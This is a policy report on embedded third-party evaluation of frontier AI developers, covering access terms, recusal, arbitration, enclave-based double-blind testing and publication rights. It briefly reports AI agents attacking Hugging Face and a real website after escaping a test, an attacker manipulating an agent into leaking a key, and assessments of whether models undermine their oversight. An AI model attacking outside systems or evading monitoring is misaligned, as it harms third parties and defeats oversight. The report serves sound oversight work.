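In September 2026, OpenAI said publicly that it wants outsiders to assess its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity well enough (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The assessors would check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff kept to the conditions in the argument. OpenAI expects several assessors to cover different parts according to their expertise.

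### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum (Stosz et al.), sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. If every serious evaluator insisted on these conditions, a developer couldn't get weaker terms by switching evaluators.

Under AEF-1, an evaluator's pay must not depend on what it finds. Developers can accept this easily, and OpenAI already has the same rule. A stronger clause would also cover access, credits and renewal. A breach would be hard to prove, though, because a developer can nearly always find another reason not to renew.

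The standard also requires people who own shares in the developer to recuse themselves. This rule is stricter than Brundage and colleagues' ban, which covers only lead auditors. The stricter rule is simpler to check and leaves less to argue about, but it excludes more of the few qualified people.

Evaluators can also use AEF-1 to report the conditions they worked under, as Transluce plans to do for its work at OpenAI. If others do the same, readers can compare their terms even when the contracts stay private.

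The Forum followed this with its 2026 open letter on minimum conditions for embedded assessments. The letter calls for each developer to host several organisations with different viewpoints. Two evaluators studying the same company may then each hold half of the evidence for a problem, but ordinary confidentiality terms would prevent them from telling each other. Their contracts should therefore allow them to share confidential material with each other, or at least with a broker who could connect the evidence.

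### The embedded assessments of 2026

Evaluators mostly tested models remotely until March 2026, when METR sent one person to work inside Anthropic. By December, developers had agreed to at least seven more embedded assessments, including two that METR plans at OpenAI.

| Evaluator and developer | Staff and time | What the evaluators examine |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person for three weeks | Part of the system that monitors internal AI agents |
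| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | A small team, six days on site | What agents did in the Hugging Face incident |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, with no fixed end | Risk assessments that draw on internal tools and data |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their own oversight |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | What happens inside models during training |
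| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and monitoring |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from early December | Six weeks | OpenAI's own tests of alignment |

The effort has grown quickly, from three person-weeks for METR's exercise in March to the roughly 100 that Apollo's team will spend. The early assessments were also narrow by design, since one was a pilot and the other investigated a single incident. At OpenAI in the summer, the evaluators had so much material and so little time that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. More staff or a longer stay would have been as useful there as more documents.

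METR's arrangement at Anthropic since October is the deepest so far. Its six staff there have company equipment and desks, and EconoTimes reports that they have access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR has already used this access for work that outsiders couldn't have done before. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential details from the assessment.

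OpenAI announced its four partners on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ a good deal. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not give models a reason to undermine their oversight and that models have not tried to undermine it when used by OpenAI's staff. In the first stage, Apollo will have access to selected models and intermediate versions, relevant training data and monitoring records, and to researchers who can explain them.

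METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and decide what to search for, which is one of the better terms in the agreements. METR can't look at other runs in the first phase, but OpenAI chose the largest one, which is hard to dismiss as a convenient sample. The agreement to assess monitoring is only preliminary.

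Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read the models' raw reasoning, a large number of records from earlier training and testing, and OpenAI's safety cases. It can also use some of its own tests and tools. OpenAI selects which internal tests Transluce sees.

Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings, has a contract with a different purpose. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He is glad OpenAI is getting the help, and anyone who wants safer models should be too. But a broker should keep such work separate from assessment, because an evaluator that helps to fix a training run will later find it harder to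 judge the result.

### Employee-like access, promised and delivered

Two promises in September 2026 raised expectations for these agreements. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" (quoted by SE Gyges) and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and study training as well as finished models. OpenAI's Sam Altman then also promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea, according to Charnock and colleagues.

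OpenAI's agreements grant less than Altman promised. Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". Seven weeks earlier, Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that meaningful outside testing required access equivalent to an employee's. It wrote that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was probably right to accept the access it could get, since limited access is better than none. But the difference between the two posts suggests that even a respected evaluator has little bargaining power on its own.

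Critics have focused on the limits on talking to employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo's agreement requires it to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with an employee who contacts it but whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

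That restriction could keep evaluators from learning what they most need to know. The employee with the most to tell them may work on a team nobody thought to list, and she is unlikely to speak freely once the company knows about the conversation. Developers have a fair reason to worry that casual conversations and Slack messages will expose unrelated projects, customers' data or private complaints about colleagues. A developer could address much of this by giving evaluators access only to the channels about safety and training.

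OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It said that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that they can use a process to get OpenAI to confirm what they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

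Her answer points to the underlying disagreement, which is over how much evaluators should see. OpenAI starts with a safety claim and provides the evidence that seems relevant to it. This limits how many secrets it shares and suits an evaluator that already knows what to look for. The critics want evaluators to have broad access by default, so that they can find problems nobody has made a claim about. A narrow start is understandable for a pilot, but the summer's incident surprised OpenAI, and an evaluator who can see only the evidence for an agreed list of claims is poorly equipped to find other problems that OpenAI hasn't anticipated.

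Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI set up voluntarily, and calls its partners credible. He also thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge of 12 September, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. He takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating to a weaker commitment. It is too early to tell, but Transluce's fuller assessment, planned for early 2027, will be a good test of whether the access deepens.

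### Access equal to that of internal staff

"Employee-like" access is too vague a term for a contract, because a developer's employees include both its chief scientist and its receptionists. Charnock and colleagues define it better, as the same access given to employees who do similar risk assessments, or to senior alignment researchers.

The parties can check what this standard requires. If the evaluator asks for a database of flagged agent behaviour and the developer hesitates, they can ask whether the developer's own risk team uses it. The evaluator is also entitled to any new tool the risk team gets, without an amendment to the contract.

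If a developer tells its own risk staff very little, as some may, an evaluator with equal access would have the same blind spots. Charnock and colleagues' proposal that developers grant other requests by default would help, and they want developers to explain any refusal to the evaluator. They also want evaluation to continue all year, so that evaluators can see whether a developer's corrections last. Where that isn't yet possible, they would accept regular reviews of flexible length, with extra ones after serious events.

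Broad access exposes more secrets, sometimes by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, seating them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take out of the building. They argue that on-site work can be safer than remote access for the most sensitive systems, because the developer can use physical controls. Supervision has a drawback for the evaluator, because if a company employee watches every search, the developer will know which problem the evaluator is pursuing well before the evaluator has finished.

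### Recusal and cooling-off periods

A broker starts the recusal process before anyone joins the team. Each proposed member declares any shares in the developer, recent jobs or job applications there, and close relationships with its staff. Someone then decides whether each tie is serious enough for exclusion, and records the decision. An excluded person must stay out of the meetings and documents as well as off the list of authors, because a friendly remark in a planning meeting can influence a report as much as an edit to the text.

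OpenAI's right to screen Transluce's staff is partly reasonable, because a company is entitled to keep a competitor's shareholder away from its secrets. But OpenAI could also use a broad definition of "conflict" to keep out a persistent critic. It would be better for a broker to decide, using a written standard and any evidence the developer provides about a person's shares or security record.

A complete ban on social ties may be unworkable in such a small field. METR tries to reduce conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Disclosure is honest, but readers still have to guess how much a friendship mattered. A broker could at least make sure someone without the tie checked the relevant part of the work.

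A cooling-off period requires evaluators to wait before taking certain jobs. Charnock and colleagues mention it as a way to protect trade secrets, since an evaluator who moved to a competitor might take a developer's ideas along. Brundage and colleagues want it to protect the evaluator's judgement, because an evaluator who can't join the developer for a year has less reason to try to impress it during the assessment. Protecting trade secrets calls for limits on jobs at the developer's competitors, while protecting judgement calls for limits on jobs at the developer itself, so a contract should specify which jobs it restricts. OpenAI's protocols cover both the disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

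A cooling-off period could be hard to enforce against individuals. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally won't enforce a contract that stops someone from taking a new job. A broker could still refuse to assign an evaluator to a company she had just left. It would have less power over evaluators who leave to join a developer, because they no longer need the broker's approval.

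A rule for individuals also doesn't cover a sale of the whole organisation. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal is a good sign of independence, but another evaluator's owners might hope for an offer, and that hope would influence them far more than any fee. Contracts could forbid takeover talks during an assessment and for a year afterwards. They should at least require both sides to disclose any talks.

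### After a refusal

Giving a reason for each refusal takes a developer almost no effort, and requiring one could be useful because different reasons have different remedies. If a file would reveal customers' private data, the developer could remove the customers' names, and if a request is outside the agreed scope, the evaluator could ask for a wider one. With the reasons on record, a broker could also notice if a developer refused a file to one evaluator for security reasons but gave it to another a month later.

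If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, redactions or other conditions, it first raises the matter with its contact there, then with OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar process, in which a senior employee would be formally responsible for the developer's response and serious disputes would go to the board or an equivalent body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would also publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and report on its progress.

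These routes at least bring a dispute to people who don't manage the work being evaluated. However, the committee and the trust are still part of the developer's governance, and an evaluator can't appeal further if they side with the managers. Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body as the assessments mature.

Kalkar and colleagues propose binding arbitration, which would give an outsider the final decision. Under an arbitration clause, the evaluator might submit its request and the developer's reason for refusing. The arbitrator could then read the disputed file in private and decide whether the developer must hand over all of it, part of it or none of it. The parties should choose the arbitrator and complete her security checks before work begins, since a developer could otherwise cause delay by objecting to candidates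 for weeks.

Speed matters a lot in a short assessment. A six-week assessment has 30 working days. If the evaluator's contact takes three days to reply, the executives take five and the board committee takes ten, the evaluator loses 18 days and has only 12 left to use the file, even if it wins the dispute. If an arbitrator had to rule within three days, most of the assessment time would remain. The contract could also extend the work by the length of any dispute, so that the developer would gain nothing by being slow.

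A developer might still ignore the ruling. Courts can enforce an arbitrator's decision, but they may take months, and an unpaid evaluator would struggle to show how much money it had lost. The developer could leave a deposit with the broker and forfeit it for defying a ruling. A $5 million deposit would discourage refusals made for convenience, but it wouldn't persuade a company that expected handing over the file to cost it $50 million in lawsuits and lost sales. The evaluator's best remedy would then be to tell the public that the company had defied an arbitrator, which the company would find much harder to explain than an ordinary refusal.

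### Legal protection for contracted evaluators

Testing a company's defences without permission can be a crime, so an evaluator needs written authorisation for everything it plans to attack. It also needs a promise that the developer won't sue over honest mistakes or an unfavourable conclusion. Longpre and colleagues proposed similar protection for researchers who work without an invitation, but a contracted evaluator can negotiate the promise in advance.

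A developer can authorise tests only on systems it controls. If an agent escapes from a test and enters another company's network, that company hasn't consented and may sue both the developer and the evaluator. The evaluator should ask the developer to cover such claims, particularly when the developer built the test environment. Otherwise, a small non-profit could go bankrupt because of someone else's configuration error. A broker could buy insurance for all its evaluators, or a government institute could take on some of the liability, as the Oxford memo suggested.

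Courts can also demand an evaluator's records. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance how to handle such demands. In the excerpts from its 2025 contracts, OpenAI allowed disclosures required by law if the evaluator tried to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. If developers expect every note to end up in a lawsuit, they will share less. A law protecting evaluators' notes from lawsuits could encourage candour, but people harmed by a model might then lose evidence they need to prove their case.

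Embedded evaluators also risk retaliation. Laws that protect whistleblowers often cover a company's own employees, so they may not protect an evaluator who works at the company without being employed by it. A contract could allow the evaluator to report a serious danger to a regulator without breaching confidentiality. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic could agree to this term now, but only a legislature could require it of every developer.

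### Which terms a broker could enforce

A broker can enforce terms a developer has accepted and withhold work from evaluators that break its rules, but some protections require power over people who have not signed any agreement.

| Term | What a broker could do | What would need a law |
|---|---|---|
| Access equal to that of internal staff | Hold a developer to a contract it has signed | Make a developer sign, or keep evaluators in place after it cancels |
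| Reasons for refusals | Require them in the contract and publish the pattern | Fine a developer that refuses without good reason |
| Binding arbitration | Supply an arbitrator and hold a deposit | Bind a developer that never agreed to arbitrate |
| Recusal and cooling-off | Keep conflicted people off the work it assigns | Stop a developer from hiring its former evaluators |
| Legal protection | Obtain promises from the developer and buy insurance | Protect evaluators from prosecution and from claims by outsiders |

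Brokers would have much more bargaining power if developers needed them. A developer that wanted a licensed audit under a future law, or cheaper insurance, might have to accept the broker's whole contract. While participation is voluntary, the broker has to limit itself to terms that developers will tolerate, and it will probably drop unannounced visits and binding arbitration first.

Charnock and colleagues cite American laws and regulations on inspections of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. Those inspectors keep their legal right of entry even if the last visit went badly, whereas METR has no such right at Anthropic. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The most useful thing it could propose would be a right of access that Anthropic could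 not withdraw.

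## Protecting company secrets and test questions

Even a developer that has agreed to generous access will worry about what an evaluator might leak. The evaluator also needs to keep its questions secret, because a test loses much of its value once the developer has seen them. A contract can forbid each side from misusing what it learns about the other. In the summer of 2026, Google and several partners tried a stronger safeguard, running a test that hid the model's weights from the evaluators and the questions from Google.

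### Two sets of secrets

A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without paying to train it, and could remove its safeguards. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and notes that some developers may want to withhold the weights even from some of their own staff.

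Most evaluators therefore leave the weights with the developer and send their questions through the developer's own interface, where the developer can read them. The developer can promise not to log the questions, but the evaluator can't verify this, and even an honest developer might accidentally include them in its training data. If a safety test contains 500 requests for help with violent crime, a model trained on them may refuse all 500 but still comply with a similar request that wasn't in the test.

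Evidence suggests that such leaks are common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that it describes as finding strong signs of leaked test material in about half of 31 models. It also cites work that found leaks inflate scores more in larger models. Some questions are also sensitive in themselves. For example, a government's test of hacking skills might reveal which attacks that government fears most.

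Developers and evaluators would find it easier to trust a third party that had no use for their secrets. A broker that trains no models gains nothing from seeing the test questions and has no product that the developer's weights would improve. It could run the questions at the developer's site. But both sides would then depend on the honesty of the broker's staff and the security of its computers. The 2026 test used hardware to reduce that dependence.

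### How an enclave keeps a secret

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs agreed software on data that nobody outside the enclave, including the computer's owner, can read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the computer's chip, which uses them to make a key for signing messages. Each time an enclave starts, the chip makes a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a technician who opened the machine and copied its memory would get scrambled data.

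Encryption can't stop the software inside the enclave from sending the questions to someone, so each side needs to check what that software is before uploading anything. This check is called attestation. As each layer of software loads, the enclave computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report of these fingerprints, and the manufacturer's certificates show that the signature came from a genuine chip. The evaluator compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to. It also supplies a random number that the report must include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

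A matching fingerprint proves only that the software is the agreed version, so someone still has to read that version's code and judge whether it is safe. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same fingerprint. An evaluator without the skill to check the software can rely on someone else, and a broker could check it once for all its evaluators.

Enclaves still require some trust. The cloud company and the chip's manufacturer could defeat the protection if they worked together, and so could a thief who stole the manufacturer's certification keys.

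### Testing Gemini without showing Google the questions

AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute each ran a separate test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model. Google supplied the weights, the software that runs the model and a machine in its cloud.

AVERI's questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark with more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories. MLCommons, which develops it, had kept some prompts in reserve, and no model had processed the ones AVERI used. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute brought its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore's context.

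OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, supplied PySyft, the program that passes code and approvals between the parties. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps.

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its questions and the code that puts them to the model.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
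3. Both parties ask the enclave for its signed fingerprints and check them.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each can upload a dummy model or dummy questions for the other to practise on.
5. Both upload their real material and code. Either can black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and tells the enclave whether it approves.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they agreed on beforehand.

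Blacked-out code is an obvious place to hide something that copies the questions. To let an evaluator approve code it can't fully read, PySyft's makers check that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

In AVERI's test, only AVERI decrypted the model's answers, and its staff graded them. According to MINT Research, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned about the method but not how Gemini did. If the questions stayed secret, AVERI can reuse them on Google's next model, and a better result will be more likely to reflect a real improvement.

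### What the evaluators still had to trust

The code check was incomplete. Google's engineers would have had to rebuild much of the software around Gemini to make it run entirely on open-source components, and the partners decided this was too much work for a pilot. AVERI therefore knowingly accepted some proprietary code that it could neither read nor check against the list. There is no sign that this code did anything improper, but AVERI was relying on Google's good faith for that part of the system, much as it would under an ordinary contract.

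AVERI depended on Google for part of the evidence that Google couldn't see the questions, because Google's services signed and verified the attestation report on what the enclave was running. The source code for the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders couldn't rebuild an identical copy because each build uses private signing keys. A broker could help by renting the machine from a cloud company unconnected to the developer and arranging for someone else to verify the report.

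OpenMined came closest to acting as a broker in the pilot. It doesn't sell a frontier model and didn't grade the one being tested, but it has ties to Google. Trask lists both OpenMined and Google as affiliations, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* thanks Google, Microsoft and Meta for early funding. A permanent broker should probably have fewer ties to the companies whose secrets it handles.

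The pilot also involved one small model on one chip, an Nvidia H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill 1,000 gigabytes and need at least 13 such chips, and the connections between them would need protection too. Google took less risk than it would have with an unreleased model, because Flash-Lite had been generally available since July 2025.

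Even with a perfect enclave, a developer could still produce misleading results. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tried 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and published the best result. A developer could do the same with double-blind tests unless a broker recorded every run. It could also submit a safer model than the one it sells. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes addressing the second problem by using enclaves to let users verify that they are interacting with a compliant model.

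### Most of the work is getting agreement

Running a model in an enclave adds less than 5% to the computing needed. Trask and colleagues found that the time people spent on legal agreements and code review was a larger burden.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial that gives some idea of the time involved. OpenMined ran it with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a frontier model, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of a secret test. With everyone on the same call, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

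Nobody in that trial had a real secret to protect, and the model's design was visible to everyone. Lawyers and engineers guarding a commercial model would presumably need far longer than 27 minutes. A broker could save much of this time with standard agreements. Six developers and ten evaluators would need 60 contracts if every developer signed with every evaluator, but only 16 if each organization signed one with a broker.

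The 2024 trial also identified a problem that will matter more as models grow. When many chips work on one model, an observer may be able to learn something about its design from the timing of the messages between the chips, even if the messages are encrypted.

### Contracts, vaults and background checks

Evaluators mostly rely on older protections, and each costs them something.

| Protection | What it protects | What the evaluator loses |
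|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Whatever the contract covers, through the threat of a lawsuit | Freedom to discuss what it knows |
| On-site work on company machines | Weights and records that are too sensitive to leave the building | Privacy, since the company may see its questions and searches |
| Data vault | Documents and logs, by limiting what users can copy or keep | Its own copy of the evidence |
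| Staff vetting | All kinds of secrets, by keeping out people who seem likely to misuse them | Time, and some potential staff |
| Secure enclave | Weights and test questions together | Freedom to change the test as it goes along |

A confidentiality agreement is the cheapest of these protections, but it works mainly by punishing a leak afterwards. A court can award damages, but it can't make a leaked test question secret again. Such agreements also make evaluators cautious in public. METR's internal policy tells staff not to remark that no developer has a model close to doing some task, because they may know from confidential work whether that is true. Even confirming that METR lacks access to a model can reveal information. New staff practise with mock questioning. These precautions are reasonable, but they prevent some of the people who know most about unreleased models from saying much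 about them.

A data vault is a controlled environment where an evaluator can consult records but can't freely copy or keep them. The EU's Digital Services Act mentions vaults as a way to share platforms' data, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest them for AI. Vaults suit records better than live models. Their main drawback is that the evaluator no longer has the evidence behind a finding if the developer later disputes it. A broker could keep a sealed copy that neither side could alter.

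Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body, or a contractor it trusts, check the evaluator's computer security and its staff. Organisations that mishandled secrets could lose their licences. If every developer accepted the same check, evaluators would not have to repeat the process for each company, and a developer would find it harder to reject a critic on vague security grounds.

Kalkar and colleagues find no tested consensus on how strict these protections should be. They warn that weak protection will discourage developers from sharing information, while excessive protection will give them an excuse to withhold it. One way to settle particular cases would be to ask who a leak would harm. For example, a list of planned release dates could help a competitor for a few months, while stolen weights could do damage for years.

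### When the evaluator gets hacked

Vetting does little to prevent honest mistakes. METR (2026) disclosed in August that it had had two security incidents earlier in the year, and its account shows that the causes can be ordinary.

In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in an app written largely by AI silently switched off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker got an agent to reveal the key that METR used to reach one developer's public models, and used it for three weeks to steal about $600,000 worth of usage. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a lot of tokens and produce a lot of error messages. The developer had also provided the credits free, so the key had no spending limit and METR received no bill that could have alerted it to the theft.

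In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. They may have been looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally opened a route into a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain only material from public models, but it also held some outputs from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had briefly probed the same route, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read the data.

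METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. Its internal barriers worked in March, when the attacker could not steal a key to secret models from the researcher because the researcher had no access to them. The barriers partly failed in May because somebody had put files in a place they didn't protect. METR has since hired a head of security, moved its public services onto separate systems and set up alerts for unusual spending.

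An evaluator that serves several developers can also spread one mistake among them. Irregular had used its faulty hacking exercise, which accidentally let models reach the internet, with several customers. The fictional target's name matched a real web address, and a few models attacked the real site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports no evidence that any customer's data leaked. The company waited to publish its account until all the customers involved had commented publicly. This was considerate to them, but other evaluators might have wanted the warning sooner.

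A broker could be a more attractive target than METR or Irregular because it might know every developer's release dates, security weaknesses and disputes with evaluators. Suppose six evaluators each hold a different developer's secrets, and each has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year. The chance that at least one developer's secrets get out is then about 11%. A single broker holding all six sets, with the same 2% chance of a leak, would leak less often, but each leak would expose all six companies. The expected number of companies exposed would be the same, 0.12 a year, and the broker would probably attract more skilled attackers.

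The broker protects secrets best by holding as little confidential information as possible. It can arrange a double-blind test without storing the weights or the questions, and delete release dates once they have passed. Separate teams for rival developers would reduce the risk of gossip, but someone senior would still need to see all the contracts to notice when one company was offering worse terms than the others.

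### What an enclave can't examine

Enclaves work best for fixed sets of questions. To find out whether a model refuses 500 dangerous requests, an evaluator needs only a short program, which both sides can approve once and reuse on the next model. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect the method to be especially valuable for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

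Cybersecurity tests may be hard to run in an enclave, which stays secure partly by restricting what can leave it. Irregular says that realistic hacking exercises sometimes need controlled internet access. Testing whether a model can explain a known attack would be much easier in an enclave than testing whether it can carry out a long attack using outside websites.

Enclaves are also awkward when an evaluator wants to follow up a surprising result. If every change to the code took another 27 minutes to approve, ten changes would take four and a half hours of both sides' time. The two sides could approve a more flexible program at the start, but it would then be harder for the developer to be sure that the program couldn't extract secrets. Because both sides must approve the code, a developer can also block a test it dislikes. Encryption can't resolve that disagreement, so the parties would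 still need an arbitrator.

Other questions are about a developer's conduct rather than its model's answers. An evaluator who wants to know whether managers ignored a warning, or whether staff bypass the monitoring system, has to read records and interview people. Charnock and colleagues recommend on-site assessments for this. Evaluators can also combine on-site work with an enclave. Transluce, for example, plans to use some of its own tests at OpenAI. It could run any secret questions in an enclave, then use its desk in OpenAI's offices to look through the training records for an explanation of the results.

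## Who decides what evaluators may publish

Even when evaluators take no money from developers, the public can be misinformed if developers decide which reports are published. Suppose unpaid evaluators assess ten models and honestly conclude that six are safe enough and four are not. If the developers block three of the four unfavourable reports, six of the seven published reports are favourable, and the apparent pass rate rises from 60% to 86%.

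A developer's control over publication can also make evaluators less frank. An evaluator that has spent four months on a report will be tempted to accept milder wording if the alternative is to publish nothing. Even an evaluator that takes no fee has this incentive, because its donors want to see results.

### From a veto to full control

| Who decides | What the developer can do before publication | Example |
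|---|---|---|
| The developer | Refuse permission to publish | OpenAI's 2025 contracts |
| The evaluator decides on conclusions, the developer on evidence | Remove any non-public information | METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic |
| The evaluator, with redactions on limited grounds | Ask for the removal of confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
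| The evaluator, after hearing the developer | Point out errors and suggest changes | A contract that a broker could write |
| The evaluator alone | Nothing | Tests of models that anyone can download |

In the contract excerpts from 2025, evaluators could publish research only after OpenAI had reviewed it and approved it in writing. The company said it checked reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it had cleared reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. Outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI withheld approval, because a blocked report leaves no public trace.

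The same contracts treated anything an evaluator discovered using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. A model counted as unreleased if the public didn't have it on the evaluator's planned publication date. This restriction therefore no longer applied if OpenAI released the model despite a minor fault, but it remained if the evaluator found something so serious that OpenAI never released the model. Another excerpt ended confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, by which time a developer that releases a model every two months would have released a dozen more.

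METR has better terms at Anthropic. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes emphasized that it could require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both accounts can be true, because a company can leave an evaluator's conclusions alone and still remove much of the evidence for them.

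### OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators

Transluce has editorial control over the report on its six-week pilot at OpenAI, with two restrictions. OpenAI will see the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one of them. Transluce can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

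The restriction on internal models could matter more than the redactions. OpenAI's internal models carried out the attack on Hugging Face in the summer. If Transluce found similar behaviour in the internal model it studies, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings, but it couldn't publish the result. OpenAI may reasonably want to keep an unannounced product secret, but a time limit on the restriction, such as six months, would mostly protect that secrecy without hiding a dangerous result indefinitely.

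Apollo Research has negotiated more specific terms with OpenAI. It will publish two reports, one on whether training gave models a reason to undermine their oversight, and one on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect such behaviour. According to Apollo's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo calls these permissions "meta-transparency" rights and considers them an essential part of the pilot.

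The rule against removing a finding because it is unfavourable will be hard to enforce. Almost everything an evaluator sees inside a developer is confidential, so the developer can usually cite confidentiality when it wants to remove a finding it dislikes. If a log shows that staff ignored an alarm, OpenAI can truthfully say that the log is confidential. A stricter contract would require the developer to name the harm that publication would cause, such as helping an attacker or revealing a training method to a competitor.

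Timing also affects what a report can achieve. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include responsible disclosure periods before publication, and the principles it published in September would give developers time to fix problems first, as Constantin reported. A delay makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could exploit if they read about it before the company fixed it. There is much less reason to delay a finding that managers overruled a safety team, because there is nothing to patch. A contract could allow up to 90 days for the first kind of finding and two weeks for the second. Because 90 days is longer than the usual gap between a leading developer's releases, the evaluator should be able to warn the public sooner if the company releases the model without fixing the problem.

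### From an interview to a public report

Apollo's terms also allow it to publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

In an invented example, an evaluator working under these terms is studying whether models have tried to undermine their oversight during internal use. An engineer on OpenAI's approved list mentions that one team switched off its monitoring software for three weeks in August because it was producing too many false alarms. If she is right, nobody was watching that team's AI agents for misbehaviour during those weeks, so the evaluator should be less confident that no model misbehaved.

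The evaluator first looks for confirmation that doesn't depend on her. Suppose the evaluator has the team's monitoring records, which contain about 40 alerts a week in July and none for three weeks in August. After checking that the agents were still running, it can report the gap from the records alone. If the records fall outside the agreed scope, it has to request them or ask OpenAI for an attestation.

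OpenAI might confirm the engineer's account, decline to, or offer a vaguer statement, for example that the team was "adjusting its monitoring". The evaluator should be free to reject wording it thinks would mislead readers and to treat that answer as a refusal to confirm.

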